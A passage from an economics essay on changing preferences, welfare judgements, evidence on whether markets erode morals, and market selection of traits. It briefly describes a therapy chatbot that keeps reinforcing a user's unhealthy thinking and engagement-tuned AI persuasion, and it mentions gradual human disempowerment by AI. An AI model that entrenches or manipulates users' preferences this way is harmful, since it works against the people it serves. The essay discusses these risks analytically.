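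One can describe almost any change of preference in this way by making "having spent eight years without the craft" part of the situation. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) examines when the theorems of welfare economics would hold in an economy full of advanced AI systems. He grants that one can often write down a single ranking that includes the context, but argues that this leaves open which context should count for welfare, particularly when somebody can manipulate the context. In the workshops, the single ranking would put K/K first for an owner in year 0 and R/R first for the same owner in year 8, and the economist would still have to decide which year's comparison to use.

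### Galbraith's dependence effect and Hayek's reply

The best-known economic argument about changing preferences concerns wants that an economy adds, rather than values it erodes. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith asked why rich countries still treated higher production as urgent. He thought the reason was the theory of consumer demand, in which economists take wants as given and do not compare what a person gets from goods at different times. Suppose a man who was once glad of a decent diet and a roof that did not leak now has a larger income and buys cable television and eccentric loafers. Common sense suggests that the loafers matter less, but economics students are taught not to say so, because "he is a different man; there is no real standard for comparison". Galbraith was mocking this rule. He complained that economists claimed not to know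 whether later goods satisfied people as much as earlier ones, yet still assumed that more production was better.

Galbraith then attacked the idea that wants are given. He argued that in an affluent society, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them, passively when people see what their neighbours have and want it too, and actively when producers advertise. A later edition puts advertising expenditure in 1987 at about $110 billion. He called this process the dependence effect. If production creates the wants that it satisfies, those wants cannot justify the production. Galbraith compared anyone who uses them as a justification to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

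Galbraith concluded that economists can no longer assume that welfare is greater when production is higher. Welfare may be the same, with more wants and more goods to meet them. He also concluded, more boldly, that goods people want only because of advertising and salesmanship have no urgency at all, so the last units of output would be worth nothing without these contrived wants.

The bolder conclusion would change the verdict on the workshops. Each owner earns 5 under R/R and would earn 4 under K/K. Suppose the extra unit of income buys only things that the owners learned to want after they had it. Galbraith would then count that unit as worth nothing, so R/R would be worth 4 to each owner. K/K would be worth 4 plus *w*, which is better as long as they still cared for the craft at all. So if an economist may discount wants because of where they came from, she can still diagnose the trap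 in the eighth year.

Friedrich Hayek objected to this discounting in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepted that people would not want most of the amenities of civilisation unless others provided them. He thought the innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted literature before it existed, and Hayek did not originate his own taste for Jane Austen's novels. He argued that if wants did not matter when production created them, literature and every other art would be worthless.

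Galbraith allowed that wants with frivolous or even immoral origins may still deserve satisfaction. He objected only when the process of satisfying wants also created them. But literature also creates the wants it satisfies, as Hayek pointed out, so the example defeats the bolder conclusion. To defend that conclusion, Galbraith would have to explain why a want for Austen counts and a want for loafers does not, and he could hardly do so without saying that some wants are better than others.

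Hayek showed that the origin of a later want does not disqualify it, but he did not show that people who acquire new wants and the means to satisfy them are better off than before, or that the later wants should override the earlier ones. *Welfare Criteria and Changing Tastes*, published the year after Hayek's reply, proposes a measure under which Galbraith's suspicion could be true or false. It makes economic welfare depend on both real income and the income a person aspires to, so someone whose aspirations rise along with her income may not be better off.

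Hayek's second argument is that producers influence what consumers want but don't determine it. He accused Galbraith of using vague phrases to suggest otherwise. Hayek replied that each producer tries to shape those wants, but so do all the others, and their uncoordinated efforts are only one influence among many. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what people would want.

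This concession matters where one seller can persuade people much more effectively than Hayek had in mind. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes platforms that learn which emotional states keep people engaged and tailor their persuasion to each person. According to the paper, satisfying a preference induced in this way does not amount to the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment that a person endorses on reflection and can still revise.

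But the concession hardly applies to the workshops, because nobody set out to make the owners indifferent to their craft, and no single producer could have done it. By Hayek's standard, there is no culprit and so nothing to object to. Defenders of the erosion argument would answer that the lack of a culprit is what distinguishes a multipolar trap from manipulation. The owners may have lost something even though nobody wronged them.

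### Hard cases

Someone who wants to count the lost craft as a loss has to give at least some weight to the preferences people had before the change. She could adopt the rule that economists should always judge a change by those earlier preferences, but this rule gives strange results in other cases.

Education is the obvious example. Education that only informs people raises no difficulty, but schools also try to change what pupils like. Hayek remarks that instilling a taste for literature seems to be considered one of public education's tasks. A boy who would rather be outdoors counts an hour of poetry as lost, though years later he may think it was the best hour of the week. By the rule, his teachers made him worse off. The same goes for anyone who had to drink a lot of bitter coffee before she liked it.

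Religious conversion is harder, because each of the two profiles contains a judgement on the other. Suppose a woman gives up a business career to enter a convent. Her earlier self would have thought poverty and obedience a waste of her life, and her later self thinks the same of the career. They disagree partly about facts, such as whether there is a God. An economist who knew the answer might treat one of the two selves as misinformed. But economists don't know, so they would have to take a side in a religious dispute to say whether the woman had gained or lost.

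The case most damaging to the rule is the abandonment of a prejudice. Two barbers, for example, might both refuse to serve members of a religious minority they dislike. If only one drops the ban, he takes most of the trade. If both drop it, they both earn somewhat more than before. These outcomes have the same numbers as in the workshops, with *w* as the weight each barber puts on keeping the minority out. Competition leads both barbers to drop the ban, at first with regret. Over the years they get used to their new customers, *w* falls below 1, and they would no longer bring the ban back.

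For the two barbers alone, the arithmetic is the same as for the craft. In year 0 an economist would call the open barbershops inefficient. The minority's interests would normally change this verdict, since its members would lose if the ban returned. But suppose they have equally good barbers of their own and do not care either way. Then the verdict stands in year 0 but no longer holds by the fifth year. Few people would regret this or want the economist to return to her year 0 verdict. Anyone who wants her to do so for the craft therefore needs to explain how the craft differs from the prejudice. The difference cannot be in the strength or timing of the preferences, or in how competition eroded them, because these are the same in both cases.

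A rule in favour of later preferences does no better, as the fable of the fox and the grapes shows. The fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable against utilitarians who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. Such a utilitarian would find no loss of welfare if somebody kept the fox away from the grapes, since the fox did not want them. But he had stopped wanting them because he was convinced that he could not have them, so his preference can hardly justify the arrangement that produced it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster means only an unconscious change, made in reaction to the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have.

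The fox in the fable also wrongly believes that the grapes are sour, which one could correct by giving him a grape. The harder case is a fox who knows the grapes are sweet but has stopped wanting them. The workshop owners may be like him. Neither could afford to keep the craft while the other dropped it, and an owner who keeps longing for something out of reach has a strong motive to stop. But they may instead have found other things to enjoy in their work, which would not be sour grapes. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but one might tell them apart by making the craft affordable again and seeing whether *w* recovered.

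Strict normative individualists cannot make Elster's objection either. If preferences are treated like votes in a secret ballot, as in von Weizsäcker's model, the fox has voted against the grapes. An analyst who disregards that vote because of how the fox formed his preference is starting to do what the ballot was meant to prevent, though many people would want her to in this case.

Not every such adjustment is a defect. Beneath the fable, Elster prints the prayer of Alcoholics Anonymous, which asks for the serenity to accept what one cannot change and the courage to change what one can. This advice is hard to follow in a multipolar trap, because neither owner can save the craft alone, though they could save it together. It is sensible for each owner to accept the loss, but once both have accepted it, neither has any reason to propose an agreement.

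### Do later selves have equal standing?

One objection applies even to a defender who gives up general rules and argues only about the craft. The owner in the eighth year is as real as the owner in year 0, and her preferences are just as much her own. It is unclear why she should live by wishes she no longer shares, or why others should judge her life by them. Economists do not give one person's preferences more weight because he was born earlier, and it seems equally arbitrary to favour a person's earlier self.

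*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) formalises this idea by treating a person's successive selves as a group of people. When the selves agree about every choice that is still open, the conventional measure of the person's total welfare is the utility of her first self. But a later self can agree about what to save today and still wish she had saved more in the past. Suppose the second self prefers one of two life histories and every other self is indifferent between them. The Pareto principle, applied to the selves, favours the history the second self prefers, since she gains and no other self loses. By the conventional measure, the two histories are equally good, because only the first self's utility counts.

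The Pareto principle settles that case because no two selves disagree, but in the workshops some do. Suppose each yearly self has a view about all the years and judges them by her own *w*. The selves from year 0 to year 4 would want to keep the craft throughout, and those from year 5 onwards would want to drop it throughout. Switching from either history to the other makes some selves worse off, so the test gives no verdict. The same happened in the first example, where three people ranked A, B and C in different orders.

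Favouring the first self also has practical dangers. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the start and serves those wishes from then on. If Charlie begins with unhealthy patterns of thought that he approves of, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would have come to question them without it. Similarly, if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, the policy that best satisfied those preferences would keep him one.

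The defender could reply that the owners' earlier and later selves differ in what they know, as well as in time. The earlier self knew the craft at first hand, and the later self may have half forgotten it. But the later self has lived both with and without the craft, while the earlier self had only imagined doing without it. Each knows something the other does not, so this reply does not clearly favour either.

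A better reply is that the later selves exist only because the craft was lost. If the owners had signed their agreement in year 0, *w* would have stayed at 3 and every self would have approved. In the actual history, the early selves object and only the later ones approve. Only the first history has the consent of everyone who lives through it, which seems to be a reason to prefer it. But the same argument would support the barbers' ban. Had they agreed to keep it, they would have gone on disliking the minority and approving of the ban for the rest of their lives. Any preference that nothing disturbs will have this unanimous support, so the reply favours preserving people's existing preferences, whatever those are.

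The objection from equal standing is most convincing about what to do in the eighth year. Restoring the craft then would make each current owner worse off by 0.5, and their earlier selves are no longer there to benefit. A defender can accept this and leave the workshops alone. In year 0, however, the owners still want the craft, and an agreement would be worth 2 to each of them. If the agreement holds, the later selves who would be glad to be rid of the craft will never exist.

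## Evidence on whether markets and competition change values

In the workshop example, *w* fell by a fifth each year by assumption. Researchers have studied whether competition has a similar effect on real people, using laboratory auctions, online contests, games played in remote villages and collections of folk tales, and their findings conflict.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a change in values. People may behave differently without having changed what they want, as with the owners who sold their tools. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) offers a test that treats preferences as reasons for behaviour that last long enough to explain what a person does at different times and in different situations. If an institution has changed people's preferences, and not only their incentives, the change should still be visible when they act outside that institution.

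Researchers also use "market" for several different causes, including exchange, competition and monetary incentives. For example, two people haggling over a carpet are exchanging things without competing against a rival, runners in a race compete without exchanging anything, and a parent who pays a fine for an overdue library book responds to a monetary incentive without exchanging or competing. The erosion argument is about competition, so findings about exchange or payment are only indirect evidence for or against it.

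### Hirschman's rival theses

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the older debate in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982). One side held that trade civilises people, a thesis known as *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce. Montesquieu wrote in the eighteenth century that commerce "polishes and softens barbaric ways". A merchant who wants his customers to return has to be honest and polite to them, including foreigners, and the habit may stay with him outside work.

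The opposing thesis is that market society erodes the morals it depends on. Traders need to trust one another to keep promises that no court could enforce. But people who learn to calculate their own advantage in business may begin to do so everywhere, until they keep a promise only when doing so benefits them. Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen expected markets to bring out the worst in people.

Hirschman's subtitle mentions a third possibility, that markets are too feeble to transform the society around them. The other two theses assume that markets change people and disagree only about the direction. Bowles finds the same assumption in writers as different as Edmund Burke, Marx and Hayek, and complains that hardly any of them explained how the change happens.

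### Mice in Bonn and surgery in India

The best-known laboratory evidence for corrosion comes from Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*. They offered participants a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus from animal research, and laboratories would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters bought and looked after every mouse that a participant saved. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent took the money. Others met in a market, where a seller and a buyer could split €20 by agreeing on a price, but the mouse would then die. Of the 36 sellers, 72 per cent were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. Choosing in a market rather than alone made little difference when the goods had no moral significance.

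In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, the price of a mouse's life fell steeply, but a falling price is weak evidence of further moral decay. Suppose five sellers would accept no less than €2, €5, €8, €12 and €18, and a buyer needs only one of them. If he meets one seller at random, he may have to pay €18. If all five compete, the least reluctant seller can undercut the rest at any price below €5, so the price drops to about €5 even though nobody cares less about mice. *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* (2016) acknowledges that it is generally difficult to identify where moral behaviour shows up in a market.

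The finding about pairs of traders is harder to dismiss, but it may concern only behaviour, not values. A news report, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), said that people "ignore their own moral standards" in markets, which implies that they still had those standards. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) similarly objected to the word "erode" because it implies a permanent effect that the experiments could not establish.

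Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a more serious problem. In the mouse experiment, people who decided alone did so once, while those in the market traded ten times, so the difference between the groups might come from the market or from the repetition. To separate the two, the researchers ran both individual and market versions in Zurich, each with and without repetition. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Participants could divide 20 francs between two people, but then the experimenters did not make the donation. Hardly anyone thought this morally neutral. When they asked 62 other people how most participants would judge someone who took all 20 francs, 61 expected disapproval.

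The table shows the share of participants who were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% (42 of 102) | 69.4% (68 of 98) |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% (41 of 98) | 74.5% (79 of 106) |

Between a single decision made alone and ten rounds of bargaining, the figure rises from 41 to 75 per cent, very close to what Falk and Szech had found, but nearly all of the rise comes from repetition. The market made no difference in a single decision, and its effect over ten rounds was small enough to be due to chance.

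The average willingness to take the money stayed about level from the first round to the last, so repetition did not gradually harden people either. Part of the effect of repetition comes from how people are counted. The figures for ten rounds classify each person by the lowest sum she would accept in any round, so a single selfish choice can determine her classification. Among those who decided alone ten times, 57 people changed their minds at least once. Of these people, 89 per cent would give up the donation for 10 francs or less if classified by their lowest price, but only 42 per cent if classified by their highest, which is close to the 41 per cent among people who decided once. Using each person's median price, the share is 57 per cent both with and without a market, still well above 41. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some participants treated a generous choice in one round as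 permission for a selfish one in another.

These results do not prove markets harmless, and Bartling and colleagues do not claim that they do. With about a hundred people in each condition, they could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. They also could not directly observe the lowest sum a trader would have accepted, so someone who would have settled for 8 francs but was offered 12 counts as more scrupulous than she was. To get round this, they compared the shares of people who would accept any sum up to 20 francs, and again found no reliable difference between market and individual decisions.

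Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, had already argued that the original results should be read in the opposite way. They also thought a revolution in normative economics was at stake. If people's moral preferences depended on whether they met in a market, an economist who used those preferences to judge the market would be using von Weizsäcker's stretching rod, a standard that changes with what it measures. Neither experiment comes close to establishing this, because both compared different people in different settings. To detect conversion, a researcher would have to put people through the market first and then ask them to decide alone, preferably some months later.

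### Forty-five experiments on competition

Bargaining in pairs involves exchange but little rivalry. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked research teams around the world to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, each comparing a group that competed with one that did not. They ran 45 of these designs at the same time and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them. They reported every result, so journals' preference for striking findings cannot bias the average.

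Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average. The effect was −0.085 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.147 to −0.022), so the average competitor behaved roughly as well as someone at the 47th percentile of those who did not compete. The result was almost the same when Huber and colleagues analysed all the designs in one standard way.

Results varied across the designs far more than chance would explain, so someone who ran one design at random could expect a result anywhere between −0.48 and 0.31. A single experiment with mice or leprosy patients is therefore a poor guide to how competition affects morals in general, even if it is done carefully. Huber and colleagues also found no convincing evidence of the small average harm among the half of the designs that other teams had rated higher for quality.

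Some of the designs could not have revealed a change in values. In one, participants solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence for each answer they claimed. Those who competed could win another 70 pence by claiming more than a randomly chosen rival. Competition therefore raised the reward for lying, so a person might lie more under competition even if their aversion to lying stayed the same.

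Another design comes closer to Bowles's test. Participants first positioned sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. The donation could not help anybody win, so any difference in giving would have to carry over from the contest, if only for a few minutes. In 19 of the 45 designs, the moral choice had no effect on who won. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these designs and the other 26, though they warn that they had little statistical power to detect one.

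An effect of this size would seldom change an economist's verdict by itself. In the workshops, *w* had to fall by two-thirds before the owners preferred to do without the craft. A slight fall matters only to people who were already nearly indifferent, unless it accumulates over years of competing. We cannot tell from an online session with strangers whether it accumulates or whether people recover every evening when they go home.

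In *Markets and Morality*, Chen and Reinhart randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions and measured their stated moral views and their behaviour. One condition was tournament pay, in which a worker's earnings depend on doing better than others. In low-income countries, tournament pay strengthened deontological commitments (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences), especially where outsiders were concerned. It also made productive workers donate more to charity and less productive workers donate less. In higher-income countries, the effect on deontological commitments reversed, and the effects on donations and attitudes to outsiders were not significant.

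The same kind of pay thus moved people's principles in opposite directions, which is evidence against any general law that competition erodes or improves them. *Markets and Morality* also raises the possibility of political feedback. If people who judge acts by their consequences vote for more market-oriented policies, some countries might combine high growth with steadily weakening deontological commitments. This would be conversion on a large scale, but it is a conjecture based on the experiment and has not yet been observed.

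### Fines, payments and daily work

Economists speak of crowding out when a payment or fine weakens a motive people already had. The standard example comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents at ten day-care centres in Haifa sometimes collected their children late, and six of the centres introduced a small fine. Late collections roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine about three months later, parents kept coming late as often as they had under the fine.

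Here the effect outlasted the fine, whereas nobody showed a lasting effect for the auctions. But the researchers followed the parents for only a few more weeks, at the same centres, and a change in beliefs would explain the result as well as a change in values. Parents may have concluded from the small fine that the staff did not much mind lateness. The example also involves no competition, so it is more relevant to Pigou's taxes than to traps. If a tax on dropping the craft led the owners to see the craft as something they could pay to be rid of, the tax might itself lower *w*.

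In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed fifty experiments on incentives. They often found crowding out, and less often the opposite, in which an incentive strengthens people's moral motives. They describe four ways incentives could affect moral motives. An incentive may give people information about whoever imposes it, suggest what behaviour is appropriate, make people feel controlled, or affect how they learn new preferences. Only in the last case would one expect *w* itself to change and stay changed after the incentive is removed.

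In his earlier article, Bowles collected evidence that such learning takes place. In the 1960s, the psychologists Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and found that, in under four hours, the tasks had changed their attitudes to seemingly unrelated matters, from the best way to organise a work group to abstract values about the individual and society. Nobody had mentioned these subjects during the work. The result meets half of Bowles's test, because the change appeared outside the activity that caused it, but it does not show whether the change lasted.

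Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance would explain a more durable change. Festinger held that people are uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their values and try to bring the two into line. In one of his examples, a factory worker becomes a foreman and now gives orders instead of receiving them. This clashes with opinions he formed on the shop floor, and Festinger expected him to adopt the opinions of other foremen fairly soon. The same discomfort could explain why the workshop owners' attachment to their craft faded.

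This is probably the best psychological case for conversion by competition, but it lacks a study that follows people through years of rivalry and then tests them when they are not competing. Bowles admits that few of the effects he lists have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. He also expects the effects to vary with the kind of market. A shopper can buy fruit without knowing anything about the seller, whereas an employee may spend a lifetime in one firm, whose managers have reason and opportunity to shape what she cares about. A three-minute auction between strangers is much more like buying fruit than working for a firm. If markets change values mainly through long relationships and daily work, laboratory experiments are unlikely to detect the change.

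### Fairness in fifteen societies and in folk tales

Field studies cover much longer periods, and their findings mostly support Montesquieu. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from nomadic Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri. In the simplest experiment, the dictator game, a player received a sum worth a day's local wage and decided how much to give to an anonymous partner, who had no say. The researchers measured market integration by the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This share was zero among the Hadza and 100 per cent in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana.

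People in more market-integrated communities gave more. A rise of 20 percentage points in the share of calories people bought was associated with offers about 2 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the game. Average gifts in the dictator game ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the money, and market integration accounted for about half of the variation between populations. The Au and the Sursurunga in New Guinea did not fit the pattern, because they made fairly high offers despite little market trade.

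The finding may not pass Bowles's test, even though the game takes place outside the market. Henrich and colleagues chose cash and anonymity partly because they expected these to evoke the norms for trading with strangers. People used to markets may have followed a market rule of fairness because the game reminded them of a market. They might be no more likely than anyone else to help mend a neighbour's roof.

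It is also unclear what caused what. Fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade, or some other feature of a society may encourage both fairness and trade. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, tried to address this with the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He used a catalogue of which of 2,564 motifs appear in each society's tales to build four moral indices and a market index, which measures how many concepts related to trade and money the tales contain. A market index one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.29 standard deviations more emphasis on helping and sharing, 0.41 more on trust, 0.40 more on universal values such as fairness and tolerance, and 0.44 more on guilt, shame and anger.

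The association held when Enke compared only societies within the same modern country, or neighbours less than 100 kilometres apart. To isolate the effect of markets on morals, he used differences in trade that geography could explain. Societies near old trade routes had more opportunity to trade, as did those in areas with varied vegetation, where neighbours had different things to sell. If these two circumstances affect morals only through markets, any moral differences associated with them must come from markets. Enke's estimates mostly grew with this method, and those for universal values were three or four times as large. The exception was trust, for which the effect was no longer clearly different from zero when he compared societies within countries.

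Enke calls this causal evidence tentative. The method would fail if, for instance, societies with certain morals had moved closer to existing trade routes. The jump in some estimates also calls for caution, because geography may have influenced morals in other ways. His indices also count words regardless of context, so a tale that ridicules a generous fool raises the generosity score.

The index of universal values is a ratio of concepts such as justice and tolerance to communal ones such as family, homeland, obedience and cohesion. A society can therefore score higher by caring more about fairness to strangers or by caring less about its own kin and traditions. Enke hopes that trade will reduce racism and distrust of strangers in remote regions, much as the barbers lost their prejudice by serving the people they disliked. Someone who put loyalty to her village first might interpret the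 same figures as an erosion of values.

Neither field study shows that individuals changed their values. Henrich and colleagues expect successful norms to spread through conquest as well as imitation, so fairness may have spread because fairer groups replaced their neighbours. The studies also concern exchange more than rivalry between sellers, so both of Hirschman's theses could be partly right. Generations of trade may teach people to treat strangers fairly, even if competing for a bonus tempts them to cheat.

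### Two centuries of competition

Optimists can also point to a much larger body of experience, the last two centuries. Firms and states have competed intensely over that time, and people in most countries have become richer, healthier and freer. If competition destroyed every human value that conflicted with it, one would expect the opposite.

The objection can be made using the standards of people in the past. A farm labourer in 1800 wanted enough to eat and wanted her children to live, and her descendants are far better off on both counts. This is strong evidence against the claim that competition always sacrifices what people value most. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the gains, because some of them came from laws that restrained competition by limiting working hours or keeping children out of factories. Living standards also provide little evidence about conversion, because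 they measure things that people have gone on wanting. If earlier generations had some attachment that their descendants no longer feel, its loss would not show up in the figures for income or life expectancy.

Dafoe replies that the good record depended on the value of human labour. Competing firms needed workers and had to pay them, and competing states needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Treating people well therefore helped firms and states compete. If AI systems came to do most of the work, treating people well would become a cost, and competition would discourage it. Kulveit and colleagues rely on much the same mechanism in their account of gradual disempowerment.

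Dafoe's reply explains why the past may be a poor guide, but the value of labour cannot be the whole explanation. Cotton planters in the American South competed on a world market and valued labour so highly that they kept people enslaved to get it. Labour gave workers power only where they could leave, strike or vote. Dafoe's argument therefore also needs the premise that people who lost their economic importance would lose their political power. States funded by oil rather than by taxes on their citizens' work are a partial comparison. Many of them have been autocratic, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build while their labour is valuable may survive for some time after it loses its value.

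The favourable findings about fairness may depend on a similar condition. Enke and Henrich both draw on theories in which people came to treat strangers fairly because trade with strangers required it. If those theories are right, markets supported fairness as long as people had to trust one another to do business. The theories give no reason to expect the same support in a market where that trust was no longer profitable.

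## When competition replaces the people who hold a value

If fairness to strangers stopped being profitable, it could disappear without anyone becoming less fair. Fair traders would earn slightly less than their rivals each year, leave slightly less to their children, and after some generations own very little. An economist could not judge this change by asking people to choose between their past and present rankings, because each person would have had only one.

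### Survival of the profitable

Economists first took up selection to defend their theory of the firm. Critics had objected that real managers lack the information to maximise profit. In 1950 Armen Alchian answered that it hardly matters how managers think. "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote, in a passage Blume and Easley (2007) quote at the start of *Market Competition and Selection*. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners were trying to do. Three years later Milton Friedman called this natural selection and argued that it justified treating firms as if they maximised profit.

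Alchian claimed less than Friedman. In his view a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. A kind owner can therefore stay in business until an equally capable but less kind rival turns up.

Competition may not even favour profit maximisers. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that a firm run to maximise the expected value of its dividends will almost surely go bankrupt eventually. Its owners take out so much money that a long enough run of losses exhausts what is left, whereas a firm that keeps more in reserve may last for ever.

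In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) asked who survives among people who save and invest. The traders in their model live forever and differ in their beliefs about the future, in how much satisfaction they get from each level of consumption, and in their discount factor, which measures how much next year's satisfaction counts compared with this year's. Blume and Easley proved that along any Pareto-efficient path, only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives. By the first welfare theorem, every equilibrium with complete markets is Pareto efficient, so the result applies to those equilibria too.

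A later survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), turns this into a survival index for the case where chance works the same way every year. The index is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor minus a measure of how far her beliefs are from the truth. A trader with a lower index than another trader vanishes, meaning her consumption falls towards zero.

Economists have mostly focused on beliefs, because the theorem suggests that markets move wealth towards people who forecast accurately. But it also applies to people who forecast equally well and differ only in patience. The impatient vanish even though they have made no mistake, and the path on which they vanish is efficient.

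### Two towns and three centuries

Suppose two towns trade with each other, one that spends freely on festivals and one that is thrifty. Each town acts as a single trader with logarithmic utility, so 10 per cent more consumption adds the same satisfaction whether the town is rich or poor. Both towns have the same beliefs about the future. For each year of waiting, the festival town multiplies the weight it gives to satisfaction by 0.96, and the thrifty town by 0.98.

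In this economy, an efficient path maximises some weighted sum of the two towns' utilities. An extra unit of consumption in any given year must then add equally to the sum whichever town receives it, since otherwise moving it to the other town would raise the sum. With logarithmic utility, an extra unit is worth 1/*c* to a town that consumes *c*. If *F* and *T* are the consumption of the feasting and thrifty towns in year *t*, and *a* and *b* are their weights, then

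*a* × 0.96ᵗ / *F* = *b* × 0.98ᵗ / *T*, and so *F* / *T* = (*a* / *b*) × (0.96 / 0.98)ᵗ.

The ratio falls by about 2 per cent a year. In the table, the feasting town starts with nine times the consumption of the thrifty town. The last column assumes that the towns' total consumption starts at 100 and grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Ratio of feasting to thrifty town's consumption | Feasting town's share | Feasting town's consumption with 3% growth |
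|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 90% | 90 |
| 50 | 3.21 | 76% | 334 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 53% | 1,030 |
| 107 | 0.99 | 50% | 1,180 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 13% | 4,700 |
| 300 | 0.02 | 1.8% | 12,900 |

Without growth, the feasting town's consumption would fall from 90 to 1.8 over the three centuries and continue towards zero. Blume and Easley's theorem applies to this case because it assumes that total consumption stays within fixed limits. With 3 per cent growth, the town loses its share just as fast, but its consumption rises every year and ends more than 140 times as high as it began.

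A law that prevented the decline would fail the efficiency test. Suppose total consumption stayed at 100 and a law fixed the shares at 90 and 10 for ever. For a little extra consumption today, the feasting town would give up as much as 59 times that amount in year 100 (1/0.96¹⁰⁰). The thrifty town would provide the extra consumption today in return for anything above 7.5 times as much in year 100 (1/0.98¹⁰⁰). Both would gain from a trade at any rate in between, so the law is inefficient. In a free market the towns would make such trades. Each year the feasting town would consume 4 per cent of its wealth and the thrifty town 2 per cent, and both would invest the rest.

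The feasting town loses its share because it pays for festivals with money that the thrifty town would have invested. If the thrifty town also held festivals but paid for them by spending less on clothes and furniture, it would keep its lead. Patience here can therefore stand for any trait that makes people invest money instead of spending it on something they value. Long holidays and almshouses would have the same effect as festivals if people paid for them out of savings. Refusing to buy profitable shares in an objectionable business would too, because lower returns also slow the growth of wealth.

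These results depend on the assumptions. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, note that selection for accurate beliefs can break down if total consumption rises too fast, if some markets are missing, or if traders' patience is correlated with their beliefs. Rapid growth can even reverse the outcome for the two towns. With logarithmic utility, doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit. If the feasting town's satisfaction instead rose as the power 0.8 of its consumption, doubling consumption would reduce that value by only about 13 per cent. With 3 per cent growth, the feasting town would then be more willing than the other town to postpone consumption, and it would eventually own nearly everything despite its lower discount factor.

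When markets are incomplete, people with accurate beliefs can lose their share of wealth to people with mistaken ones. In an example of Blume and Easley's, two investors start with equal wealth and buy an asset that doubles in value each period. One of them wrongly believes that it triples, so he saves more. The other cannot bet against him, and after ten periods she holds less than 2 per cent of their joint wealth. In another of their models, firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Only profit maximisers survive, but the economy is inefficient in the long run. An economist could object to both outcomes in the usual terms, but she would propose completing the markets, and the feasting town still loses its share when markets are complete.

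### Who loses when a share shrinks

If the feasting town were one person who lived for three hundred years, it would be hard to say she had lost anything. She sold future consumption for present consumption at a price she liked, and growth also made her much richer.

A real town consists of successive generations, but the model uses the first generation's preferences to represent those of all the later ones. Residents in year 300 might complain that their ancestors sold their inheritance. A different division of wealth would have left these residents better off, but only by giving the thrifty town less, so their complaint is about distribution. It resembles the complaint of the slaves under Hammond's dictator, though it is much weaker if growth has made the residents rich.

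The complaint is stronger for anything in fixed supply. Blume and Easley's model has a single consumption good, and growth can provide more of it. But suppose the festivals need riverside meadows, the number of meadows is fixed, and both towns spend the same fraction of their budgets on them. The feasting town would rent 90 per cent of the meadows in year 0 and 1.8 per cent in year 300. Political influence may be in fixed supply too, if it follows wealth. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said in his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, markets satisfy people's preferences in proportion to their resources. A society that once organised its year around festivals might come to treat them as the hobby of a prosperous minority.

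Some people might mind that change for its own sake, because they want the whole valley to keep celebrating. Unlike Blume and Easley's traders, they would care how others live, so the first welfare theorem would no longer guarantee an efficient result. An economist could look for an agreement under which the feasting town pays the thrifty one to join in. If the thrifty town asked for more than the feasting town would pay, the decline of the festivals would be efficient even counting these preferences.

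Economists have been more willing to question selection when the losers were mistaken. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion for comparing financial markets in which people hold different beliefs, and argues for restricting trade in some circumstances. Two people who bet against each other because they disagree about the future cannot both be right, so their willingness to bet is poor evidence that both will gain. This argument gives no reason to restrict trade between the two towns, which differ only in what they want.

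### When different people are born

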